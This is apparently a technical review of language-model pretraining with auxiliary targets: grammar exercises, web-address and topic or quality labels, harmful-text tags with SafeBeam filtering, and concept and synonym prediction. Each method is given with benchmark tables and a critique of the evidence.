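Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the "plentiful text" setting, the ordinary model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web pages, and the L2T model on 36 billion tokens of web pages and 64 billion tokens of exercises. In the "limited text" setting, both had the same 42 billion tokens of source text. This text was repeated to reach 100 billion tokens for the ordinary model, while the L2T model was trained on it once, with exercises made from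 it supplying the remaining tokens.

The main test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

| Model and setting | BLiMP, ordinary training | BLiMP, with exercises | Change in average of 11 general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million, plentiful text | 78.6% | 80.2% | −0.9 |
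| 500 million, limited text | 78.1% | 80.9% | 0.0 |
| 1 billion, plentiful text | 79.0% | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| 1 billion, limited text | 78.9% | 81.2% | −1.4 |

The exercises raised the BLiMP score by 1.6 to 2.8 points, while doubling the size of the ordinary model raised it by less than one point. The advantage appeared within the first 5 billion tokens. The largest gains, 7 to 11 points, were on rules about which parts of a sentence can move to form a question. For example, "Whose mice can Julia bring and Brett notice?" is grammatical, but "Whose can Julia bring mice and Brett notice?" is not. Agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and their nouns did not improve, but the ordinary models already got at least 93% of those pairs right.

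BLiMP is a favourable test for this method because many of the exercises also contrast correct text with a slightly damaged version. Results are weaker on the general tests, which cover reading comprehension, common sense and word prediction. The 1-billion-parameter model's near-zero overall change with plentiful text depends on a five-point gain on a test with only 100 questions. In all four settings, the exercises lowered scores on choosing a plausible continuation and on predicting the last word of a passage, two of the tests closest to what next-token training teaches directly. But the L2T models in the plentiful setting had read only about a third as much ordinary text, so the small loss is still a respectable result.

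Using a smaller share of exercises may be a better tradeoff. A model with 500 million parameters and plentiful text still gained 1.9 points on BLiMP when exercises made up 25% of the training mixture. Training on exercises alone lowered the score on a set of school science questions by 23 points. The choice of exercise also matters. In shorter runs with a single exercise each, nine of the fourteen exercises beat ordinary training on BLiMP, but training models to restore spaces cut accuracy on word forms by up to 33 points.

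Yamaguchi and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The BLiMP gain is credible because it appeared at both model sizes and in both settings, but some other results vary widely. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the exercises lowered the 500-million-parameter model's score from 53.1% to 40.6% when text was plentiful, but raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 40.7% to 58.0% when text was limited.

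## Does predicting a document's topic or quality improve a model?

Topic and quality are natural first choices for an abstract target because developers can label both automatically across a whole collection of web pages. The most direct test is in *Beyond URLs*, where Fan and colleagues found that models trained to predict such labels did slightly better on average than an ordinary model, by at most 0.6 percentage points. Giving a model the page's web address as input, with no extra prediction task, helped by 1.0 points.

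### Five labels in two positions

Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Fan and colleagues used each page's full web address, plus coarse and fine versions of a quality score and a topic label. The coarse quality score is a whole number from 3 to 5, since they kept only pages with a rounded score of at least 3. The fine score is the unrounded score times ten, so it runs from 25 to 50. For the coarse topic label, existing classifiers picked one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. For the fine label, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a short, free-form description of each document's topic and format from a snippet of its text.

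They placed each label either before the text, as input, or after it, as a target, and left it out of 10% of sequences. They then evaluated all models on nine tests covering school science, general knowledge, common sense and word prediction. The ordinary model averaged 46.7.

| Label | Example | Average, label before the text (input) | Average, label after the text (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata | 47.7 | 46.8 |
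| Coarse quality | 4 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality | 37 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | One of 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | video games, forum thread | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The models that predicted fine topics or coarse quality scores reached the ordinary model's final average after 80 billion tokens, one fifth fewer than the ordinary model used. Models given web addresses or fine quality scores as inputs needed only 60 billion. These reductions seem larger than the differences in the table because scores rise slowly late in training, so gaining half a point takes many billions of tokens.

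The benefits of the two methods were not additive. A model that received the web address and also predicted the coarse quality score did no better than one that received only the address.

### How solid is a gain of half a point?

Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs for each set-up that beat the ordinary model, but apparently trained the ordinary model only once. Its scores on all nine tests are identical to those of the baseline in an earlier paper from the same group, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025). If that run scored unusually low, every gain in the table is too large. However, four other models that showed no benefit, including one trained with an empty pair of markers before each text, all averaged 46.6 or 46.7. The average therefore seems fairly stable from run to run, and the 0.6-point gain from fine topics is probably real. The 0.4-point gain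 from coarse quality scores is less certain.

The gain from fine topics is also narrow. The model improved by 3.8 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 2.7 points on the easier of two sets of school science questions. Its changes on the other seven tests add up to a loss of 0.4 points. Some improvement on LAMBADA is plausible, because the last word usually depends on the whole passage and a better sense of the topic should help. But more than half of the apparent gain may come from better handling of prompts that contain worked examples. The ordinary model scored 30.6% with five examples in the prompt, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi report that it scored 33.0% without any.

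Another result casts doubt on whether the small gains come from the content of the labels. Fan and colleagues added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five before most texts, with no label. This model averaged 47.1, the same as the model that predicted coarse quality scores, so a model can apparently gain 0.4 points without being given any information about the document. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, and concluded that it had learned to sort texts by quality on its own. They found no such pattern for topic or format.

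Predicting labels did not visibly improve next-token prediction. Among the set-ups that did better on the tests, training loss fell clearly faster only for the one with web addresses as input. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model copying words from the address. The ordinary model trained less smoothly than the others, so they suggest that labels may make training more stable.

### Did detailed quality scores over-specialise the model?

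Predicting a one-digit score, such as 4, helped more than predicting a two-digit score, such as 37. This is odd because the two-digit score contains nearly all the information in the one-digit score, so a model could ignore the second digit and lose little. Fan and colleagues tested whether their model ignored it by having it write the score after a text, and found that its two-digit answers were highly accurate. They suggest that the model focused too much on predicting the score and learned less of other, more useful skills.

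The benchmark scores offer little support for this. The fine-score model's lower average comes entirely from one test, Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Social IQA | Average of the other eight tests | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.5 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| Predicts coarse quality | 40.6 | 48.0 | 47.1 |
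| Predicts fine quality | 36.5 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Predicts fine topics | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 |

On the other eight tests, the two quality models have the same average, and each is ahead on four. Over-specialisation should have caused smaller drops in score across many tests. There is no obvious reason why learning to grade educational value would damage a model's social judgement and leave its science and common sense intact. Dropping a model's worst test after seeing the results favours that model, so this comparison doesn't prove that fine scores are as good a target as coarse ones. But most of the evidence that they are worse comes from the dropped test.

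Fan and colleagues also cite their probes, which show the pattern that over-specialisation would produce. The coarse-score model did better when probed for topic, which neither model had learned to predict, especially in the early layers, while the fine-score model did slightly better when probed for quality. But the topic probe's test set had only 2,000 documents, so chance could shift an accuracy near 50% by a point or so. Probes also don't measure how well a model answers questions. Fine scores may have made topic somewhat harder to read from the hidden states, but it isn't clear that they made the model worse at anything.

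### How small the signal is

Surprisingly, labels at the end of a text have some effect, even though a five-token label after 4,096 tokens accounts for only about 0.1% of the model's predictions. The topic head in the worked example at the start of this report has roughly 80 times that weight.

The label also contains little information. A label with three equally common quality levels contains at most 1.1 nats, and one with 26 possible values contains at most 3.3. The total loss for predicting the text itself, at 2.8 nats per token, is about 11,000 nats.

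On the other hand, a training run of 100 billion tokens contains at least 24 million sequences, so the model sees about 22 million labels or more, which is a very large data set for text classification. The gradient from the labels may also be more consistent than the gradient from ordinary tokens, which changes direction with each word. Nobody has tested whether this explains the effect. A simple experiment could give the label tokens ten or a hundred times as much weight and check whether the gains grow or reverse.

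The small signal also limits what the negative results can show. Predicting coarse topics did not help, but perhaps only because the task was too easy or too rare to matter. An ordinary model can probably tell which of 24 broad topics a page belongs to, so there may have been little left to learn.

A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the fine topics, while simple classifiers chose the coarse ones. The gain could therefore come from the extra detail or from the larger model's knowledge, which would be expected to help a smaller model, as discussed earlier under distillation. Testing these explanations separately would require sorting the larger model's descriptions into 24 groups and training on those.

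### What the probes found

The probe results are more consistent than the benchmark results. Fan and colleagues probed an intermediate layer of each model and found that the probes were least accurate on the ordinary model for topic, quality and authorship.

| Property | Models with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Web address; fine topics |
| Quality | Web address; fine quality scores |
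| Topic | Fine quality scores as input; web address as target; fine topics as target |

As expected, training on quality scores made quality easier to read from the model. The authorship result is more interesting because no label named the author. A web address may still give a strong hint about the author, since a site often has a consistent style or a small group of writers. The effect of fine topic labels on authorship is harder to explain this way, although these labels include the page's format, which affects style.

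The topic results follow no clear pattern, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. When models received labels as input, both fine and coarse labels made topic easier to read from the model than ordinary training did, and fine labels had a small but consistent advantage. Fine quality scores were among the best input labels for topic, but as a prediction target they did worse than coarse scores.

These models read the probe texts without any labels, and the probes used hidden states from no later than the hundredth token. During training, the models that predicted labels often didn't have to predict them until after thousands of tokens. The improvement therefore appears well before the model has to predict the label, which suggests that training with labels changes how the model processes text in general. But the probes were three-layer networks, which can extract information even when it is encoded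 in a complicated way. A linear probe would better test whether training made the property easy to extract.

More training on ordinary text may also teach a model to recognize topic and quality. As a check on their method, Fan and colleagues probed Qwen2.5, a family of more capable models trained on far more text. On topic and quality, the Qwen model of similar size scored higher than both their ordinary model and their model that took web addresses as input, and the version with 7 billion parameters scored higher still. This fits the view that next-token prediction eventually teaches these properties without labels, and that labels mostly help a model learn them sooner.

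### The same labels as input

A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps explain why a label can have different effects as an input and as a target. Suppose that each training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and let f stand for the source. An ordinary model has to guess the source from the text so far, so its next-token prediction is a weighted average:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, f) · p(f | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

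The first factor describes how each source continues the text, and the second is the model's prediction of the source. A label before the text trains the first factor and makes the prediction unnecessary, because it gives the model the source. A label after the text trains the model to predict the source. The model in *Steerable by Design* does both, taking abstract features as input and predicting them itself when it generates text.

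A web address is useful as an input because it identifies the site, which the text may not reveal. It is much less useful as a target because part of it is impossible to infer from the page, so the model can only guess or memorise that part. A short description of the topic is easy to infer from the page, which may be why it works about as well in either role.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for giving a model labels as input. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's name before each document for the first 90% of training and computes the loss only on the document. The last 10% uses plain text, so that the model learns to work without the label. This last stage is necessary because a model that saw site names throughout training averaged 50.3 when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary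 model.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with this method on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 across ten tests. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. Gao and colleagues found improvements at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three collections of web text, but ran each experiment only once.

In early experiments, they also trained the model to predict the label, which slightly lowered its test scores. This result is weak evidence about labels as targets in general, because the model had to predict the label before seeing the document, as in *Step 3.5 Flash*. Step 3.5 Flash's developers later removed the labels from the loss because they assumed the model had learned to use them by then.

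A label can help without meaning anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the model's average score stayed at 56.7. Using topics written by a language model gave 56.6, and using only the ending of the site's name, such as "org", gave 56.2. The researchers conclude that labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together. The model might then learn more from the useful groups, or it might organise what it learns more clearly. Either way, the benefit of a label as input isn't evidence that its abstract meaning matters, so it doesn't support training models to predict abstract properties.

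Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi could not reproduce MeCo's gains. With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, their MeCo model averaged 46.7 with five examples in the prompt, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, model or testing software might be responsible. Their own version, which mixes labelled and unlabelled text throughout training, averaged 47.8 with full web addresses as labels, but its advantage nearly disappeared without examples in the prompt (46.9 against 46.7). The results in *Beyond URLs* also appear to use five examples, so it is unknown whether predicting labels would still help without them.

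Coarse quality scores and topics did not improve the models in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, and using quality scores together with web addresses cancelled the benefit of the addresses. The labels still helped control the model. Supplying a suitable topic label at test time raised the topic model's average from 46.7 to 47.5, and supplying a high quality score raised the quality model's average from 46.6 to 47.0. Gao and colleagues got a similar effect with invented site names. A model that only predicts labels can't be controlled this way, because it has never learned to write in response to one.

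The effect of input labels on perplexity seems to depend on whether the labels are also available when the model is used. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on text from several continents, labelled by origin. When given the labels, these models predicted unseen text better than models without labels did. MeCo models, tested without labels, had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training.

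Some labels take much more compute to produce than others. Site names take none, and FineWeb-Edu already includes quality scores. Fine topics, the best target in *Beyond URLs*, take a lot. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours to generate similar topics, roughly as much as they used to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model. A developer who saves 20% of each training run would have to train five models of that size on the same labels to save as much compute as the labels took. Fewer runs would be enough for a much larger model if the 20% saving held, but nobody has shown that it does at larger sizes.

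### Tags for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of label, placed within harmful text to mark it. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 with an ensemble of two classifiers. In text that counted as unsafe, they inserted a special warning token before each word with a probability of 5%, and they never inserted it in safe text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the model predicts this token like any other, and the loss function stays the same.

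The tag is a much stronger signal than a label at the end of a document, because it makes up about 5% of the tokens in unsafe text. It also gives the model a running estimate of harmfulness. Before any tag has appeared, the best prediction at the start of a word is

p(tag) = 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

However, the first tag shows that the text is unsafe. It appears after about 20 words on average, and from then on the model can predict more tags without judging the content. An unsafe text also has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 100 words without a tag, so an ideal predictor would grow more confident that an untagged text is safe as it gets longer, whatever it contains. Because real prompts never contain tags, this might weaken the model's warnings in long conversations, although harmful requests in standard tests are usually short.

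Maini and colleagues filter the model's output with a method called SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations of a text. At each step, it computes how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. The auxiliary prediction is therefore part of the finished system, unlike the topic and quality labels above.

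They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests. Besides tagging, they rewrote harmful pages in an educational style and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. The last row below shows the models after further training on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
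|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The rewritten and added texts account for the fall from 38.8% to 23.0%. When Maini and colleagues introduced them one at a time, rewriting brought the rate to 33.6%, refusals to 25.1% and moral lessons to 23.0%. Simply removing harmful text raised it to 43.8%. The remaining fall, from 23.0% to 8.3%, comes from the tags and SafeBeam together. The filter could account for all of that fall, so these figures don't show that learning to predict the tag makes the model safer. A separate classifier might filter the output just as well, although the tag needs no second model.

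Maini and colleagues also tested when the model should learn the tag. The rate after the maths training was about 8% when pretraining included tags, and about 30% when the model had ordinary pretraining and saw tags only in the later instruction tuning. The researchers conclude that the model has to learn the tag early. But the model pretrained with tags apparently also had the rewritten texts and refusals, which lower the rate on their own, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of timing. A tag proportion of 5% worked better than 3% or 10%.

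Sam and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by training models on the same safety data with and without tags. They used linear probes on the last layer to separate safe from harmful web pages. Without tags, starting the safety measures earlier in training made the pages slightly easier to separate. With tags, the effect was much stronger, and the model that saw them from the start had the clearest separation. This separation is almost guaranteed in the last layer, because the next-token head predicts the tag by applying a linear function to that layer's hidden state. The first and middle layers showed a similar but weaker trend, which is better evidence that the tag affected the rest of the network.

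With SafeBeam, models trained with tags from the start were generally the safest, as the clearer internal distinction found by the probes would suggest. With ordinary sampling, the safest models after pretraining were instead those trained first on safe text alone, with the safety measures, including the tags, added only after 20% or 60% of training.

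## Does predicting concepts instead of exact words improve a model?

Concept targets can give a model feedback at almost every token, whereas a topic label adds only one piece of feedback per document. This is possible because software can extract concepts from a model's hidden states or from its list of likely next words. In one experiment, a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained model while using 21.5% fewer tokens. But researchers usually change the network along with the loss, and where they tested the loss separately, it helped much less than the two changes together.

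Studies also define "concept" differently. It can mean a feature inside another model, the average content of the next four tokens, or a set of synonyms.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers have long used autoencoders for compression, by making the middle layer smaller than the input. A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer much larger than the input, but allows only a few of its features to be active at once. The version that Tack and colleagues use converts a hidden state h into features c, and then back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

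c_pre = E(h),  c = TopK(c_pre),  ĥ = D(c)

E and D are linear layers. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. For GPT-2, h has 768 numbers and c has 32,768, of which only 32 can be nonzero. The autoencoder has to rebuild the hidden state from those 32, so it does best if each feature captures a pattern that recurs in many texts. Tack and colleagues found features related to web addresses, dollar amounts, politics and an aggressive tone.

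A feature may not correspond to a single concept. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines a concept as a characteristic an input may or may not have. It calls a feature interpretable only if its values show whether one concept is present. Features often meet this standard, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work.

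An autoencoder with too few active features tends to blend concepts that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this with a small calculation. Suppose concept A occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with concept B in another 40%, and the autoencoder can activate only one feature at a time. A feature that represents A alone leaves an average squared error of 0.4. A feature that mixes A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40 reduces the error to 0.15, so training favours the mixture. If GPT-2's autoencoder contains such mixtures, a model trained on its features learns to predict them.

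### How CoCoMix works

Tack and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method Continuous Concept Mixing, or CoCoMix. They run the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the training text and convert the hidden states of its sixth layer into features. Many active features describe the text so far without affecting the next word. To find those that matter, the researchers compute an attribution score for each feature at each position t:

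aₜ = c_preₜ ⊙ ∇_c [−log p(xₜ₊₁ | D(cₜ), earlier hidden states)]

Here p is GPT-2's probability for the true next token, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The gradient measures how GPT-2's loss would change if a feature became slightly stronger. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives a rough estimate of the feature's total effect on the loss. For example, if a feature has a value of 2 and a gradient of −0.1 nats per unit, switching it off would raise the loss by about 0.2 nats. The formula uses the values from before the TopK step, so a feature that TopK removed can still get a high score.

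The four features with the highest scores become the labels for that position. As printed, the formula gives helpful features negative scores, so the highest scores would go to features that made GPT-2's prediction worse. Tack and colleagues say they aim to find the most influential features, so the sign in the formula may be a mistake.

A linear head M in the new model then predicts the labels from the hidden state hₜ at the same position:

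zₜ = M(hₜ),  L_concept = −¼ Σ log softmax(zₜ)ᵢ

The sum runs over the four labelled features. Guessing uniformly among 32,768 features gives a loss of 10.4 nats. The lowest possible loss is 1.39 nats rather than zero, because the head has to divide its probability among four correct answers. Tack and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

Finally, the model keeps the strongest predictions and compresses them into one vector, ĉₜ = W · TopK(zₜ) + b. It inserts this vector after hₜ, so the remaining layers process the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. The vector is always built from the model's own predictions of GPT-2's labels, not the labels themselves, so the model can run without GPT-2 after training.

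The attribution score depends on the true next token, so the labels contain information about that token. If the next token is ".com", a feature for web addresses is likely to score highly. The new model has to predict the label before it sees the token, so the concept loss is partly a coarser form of next-token prediction that rewards the model for predicting the right kind of word.

### Results by model size

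Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with ordinary training and with distillation, in which the new model also learns to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. Each model in the table trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy is the average score on five tests of common sense and school science.

| Parameters | Measure | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
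| 69 million | Perplexity | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 69 million | Accuracy | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| 386 million | Perplexity | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 386 million | Accuracy | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| 1.38 billion | Perplexity | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.38 billion | Accuracy | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |

The 21.5% saving comes from a longer run of 200 billion tokens, in which the largest CoCoMix model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with about 43 billion fewer tokens.

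The perplexity results are more convincing than the accuracy results. CoCoMix lowered the next-token loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats at all three model sizes. At 1.38 billion parameters, three fifths of the accuracy gain came from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question. The ordinary model scored 50.0% on it, the score expected from guessing, and CoCoMix scored 53.0%. The average gain on the other four tests was half a percentage point.

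The largest model is eleven times the size of GPT-2, yet it benefited at least as much as the smallest. If the labels mainly passed on GPT-2's knowledge, the benefit should have shrunk as the new models became more capable than GPT-2. This did happen with distillation. A model trained to match GPT-2's probabilities fell behind ordinary training partway through, especially on mathematical text, which differs from GPT-2's own training data. A weak model's features can apparently remain useful even after matching its predictions starts to hurt training. CoCoMix can also give little weight to features that don't help. In the 386-million-parameter model, the compression layer gave almost no weight to 5.8% of them.

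### The cost in compute

Tack and colleagues widened the ordinary models' layers so that both types had the same number of parameters, but CoCoMix still needs more compute because every layer after the insertion point processes two vectors per token instead of one. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, it uses about 17% more compute per token in the smallest model and about 65% more in the largest. The increase is greater in the largest model because it inserts the concepts after only a quarter of its layers. The smallest inserts them halfway through and also spends much of its compute on scoring every token in the vocabulary.

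By this estimate, the 1.38-billion-parameter model needs less text but more compute. It uses 65% more compute per token on 21.5% fewer tokens, or about 30% more in total, not counting the compute used to run GPT-2 to produce the labels. The finished model also keeps the extra vectors, so it takes more compute to run. This could still be worthwhile for a developer who is short of good text. A developer who is short of compute would want to see CoCoMix compared with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of compute, for example by being larger or training for longer.

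Tack and colleagues tested whether the extra processing alone explains the gain. They inserted "pause tokens", learned vectors with no assigned content, at the same layer of a 69-million-parameter model. CoCoMix had lower perplexity, so the content of its vectors seems to matter. The preprint's abstract lists pause tokens among the methods CoCoMix beats, but the published version's abstract mentions only ordinary training and distillation.

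### Which parts of CoCoMix help?

The other ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time, used the same small model. One tested the concept loss and the inserted vectors separately. The loss alone reduced perplexity only modestly, and inserting vectors without the loss had little effect, even though it added parameters. Using both worked clearly better than using either alone.

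A developer who adds only the loss and discards the head after training can therefore expect the modest gain. The larger gain requires permanently changing the network so that later layers can use the predicted concepts directly. Adding the concept vector to the hidden state, instead of inserting it into the sequence, avoids making the sequence longer. This also beat ordinary training but worked less well than insertion.

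Using the features with the highest attribution scores as labels, rather than the most active features, made training 17.5% more token-efficient. Tack and colleagues conclude that attribution finds the more important features. Another possible reason is that the most active features depend only on the preceding text, whereas the attribution labels also contain information about the next token.

This difference complicates another ablation, in which the model predicted GPT-2's hidden state directly. Tack and colleagues replaced the linear head with a small two-layer network and tried three measures of the distance between the predicted and actual states. All three gave worse results than CoCoMix. They suspect that the full hidden state contains noise that the sparse autoencoder filters out. But the hidden state, like the most active features, contains no information from the true next token,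 so the filtering may not be the whole explanation. Comparing those two as prediction targets would be a fairer test.

The researchers could also change the text a CoCoMix model generated by amplifying the features it predicted. They showed this with only a few chosen examples, which do not establish how much the model normally relies on those features.

### Learning concepts without another model

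Tack and colleagues suggest future work on learning the concepts during pretraining, without a teacher model. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Their model, ConceptLM, divides the text into chunks of four tokens and predicts a vector for the next chunk before predicting that chunk's tokens.

The vector c for a chunk is the average of its four hidden states from an early point in the network. The model learns a vocabulary for these vectors through vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A single codebook would have to be enormous to cover all possible chunks, so ConceptLM splits each vector into S segments, one per attention head, and gives each segment its own codebook of 64 entries.

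Two extra transformer layers read the chunk vectors so far. For each segment s of the next chunk, a head assigns a weight w to every codebook entry e, and the prediction is the weighted sum:

ĉˢ = Σₙ wₙˢ eₙˢ

The segments together form the predicted vector ĉ. The model adds it to the hidden states that it uses to predict the next four tokens. During training, it minimises three losses with equal weight:

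L = L_next + L_concept + L_codebook

L_concept is the squared distance between ĉ and the chunk's actual vector c. L_codebook moves the codebook entries closer to the vectors they stand for. In early tests with a simpler codebook, the model often mapped most chunks to a few entries. Passing the entries through a small network led the model to use nearly all of them.

The target of L_concept is the continuous average c, although Liu and colleagues describe the concepts as discrete. The codebook only restricts what the model can predict. The method is therefore similar to that of Teoh and colleagues, described earlier, in which a model predicts its own next hidden state.

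The targets may not be very abstract either. In the main GPT-2 experiments, the concept layers come before the first ordinary layer, so c is the average of four tokens' input vectors. Predicting it is close to predicting which four tokens come next, regardless of order. With 12 segments, the codebooks also allow 64¹², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, combinations, while there are only about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four tokens. Two differently worded chunks therefore don't have to share a concept.

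### What ConceptLM's target adds

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens and Pythia models, another standard design, on 300 billion. One GPT-2 comparison model has two extra ordinary layers to match ConceptLM's parameter count. The most informative comparison is with ContextLM, an earlier model that also processes text in chunks but isn't explicitly trained to predict concepts. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests.

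| Model | Ordinary | Two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 38.0 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 34.6 | – | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 40.3 | – | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 47.5 | – | 48.2 | 48.3 |

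Across the seven sizes, ConceptLM scores an average of 1.7 points higher than the ordinary model but only 0.2 points higher than ContextLM. Most of the improvement therefore comes from processing the text in chunks. Perplexity shows a similar pattern. At 1.5 billion parameters, it is 14.99 for the ordinary model, 14.60 for ContextLM and 14.40 for ConceptLM. The result for the smallest Pythia model also lacks a comparison with an ordinary model that has two extra layers, a large addition to such a small network.

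Liu and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time from a 160-million-parameter model, without changing its layers. They trained each version on 30 billion tokens.

| Losses | Average accuracy | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 39.6 | 12.64 |
| Next token and codebook | 39.8 | 12.62 |
| Next token and concept | 39.5 | 13.21 |
| All three | 40.3 | 12.64 |

The concept loss gave no benefit without the codebook loss, and made perplexity worse. This is plausible because the prediction is a mixture of codebook entries, which are of little use unless training keeps them close to the real vectors. With all three losses, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and perplexity on general text did not change. The accuracy gain is uncertain, because average accuracy varied between 39.6 and 40.5 with no clear pattern when the researchers moved the concept layers to different depths.

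For comparison, Liu and colleagues included an ordinary network trained to predict four tokens at once, which scored 38.4 with a perplexity of 14.83. They point out that multi-token prediction is known to work poorly in small models. Beating it at this size therefore doesn't show that an abstract target is better than an exact one.

To test a larger model, Liu and colleagues added the concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for the original model given the same additional training. They list a gain of 0.4 points among their main contributions, but that gain is over a third model, which had two extra ordinary layers and did worse than the original.

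ConceptLM adds much less compute than CoCoMix because its extra layers process only one vector for every four tokens. By the researchers' own formulas, these layers add about 1% to the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model, so even a small benefit could justify them. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a later system that predicts the next chunk with the same kind of codebooks but puts the concept layers in the middle of the network, so the chunk vectors can draw on more context than an average of input vectors can.

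### Giving credit for synonyms

A simpler way to make the target more abstract is to accept several words as correct. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example "this sticker can be placed here", where "attached" or "put" would also fit, but next-token prediction rewards only "placed".

An ideal next-token predictor already gives each synonym the right probability, because other texts in the training data use "attached" or "put" in similar sentences. A model might learn these probabilities from fewer examples if each example gave credit for all the synonyms, instead of only the exact word. However, it could become worse at predicting which synonym writers prefer.

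To find the synonyms, Zhang and colleagues take a model's 100 most likely next tokens at each noun, verb and adjective that is a single token. They keep up to ten that could replace the original word, using either the similarity of the tokens' vectors or the judgement of an instruction-tuned version of the model. If T* is the resulting set, including the original word, the loss at that position is

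L = (1 − λ) L_next + λ L_concept,  where L_concept = −log Σ p(t) over all t in T*

The concept loss uses no extra head. Suppose the next word is "placed", and the model gives it a probability of 20% and gives "attached" and "put" 15% each. The next-token loss is 1.61 nats, but the concept loss is 0.69, because the three words together have a probability of 50%. The concept loss does not depend on how the model divides this 50% among them, so with λ = 1, nothing at that position trains the model to prefer "placed" to the other two.

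An earlier version of this idea, in *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026), instead averages the negative logarithms of the synonyms' probabilities, which gives 1.80 nats in the example. This loss is lowest when all the synonyms are equally likely, so it trains the model to give rare synonyms the same probability as common ones.

*Beyond Tokens* tests concept prediction only on nouns, in further training of Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning on nine classification tasks, a model trained on synonyms chosen to fit their context averaged 85.0%, compared with 85.2% after ordinary further training. The synonym-trained models usually had lower perplexity on types of text they had not been trained on. But one example suggests that they also learned to predict words that aren't synonyms. For a sentence beginning "This word has appeared in 53", the ordinary model's top predictions were all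 forms of "articles". The synonym-trained models' top predictions also included "searches", "episodes" and "cases", which would change the meaning.

### What the synonym loss changes

Zhang and colleagues tested their loss on nine pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on about 2 million tokens, repeated five times, with three random seeds. They then averaged each sentence's final hidden states into one vector and compared the vectors. With the synonym loss, the similarity between vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity in meaning, and agreement rose steadily with λ. The vectors also worked better for most classification and grouping tasks.

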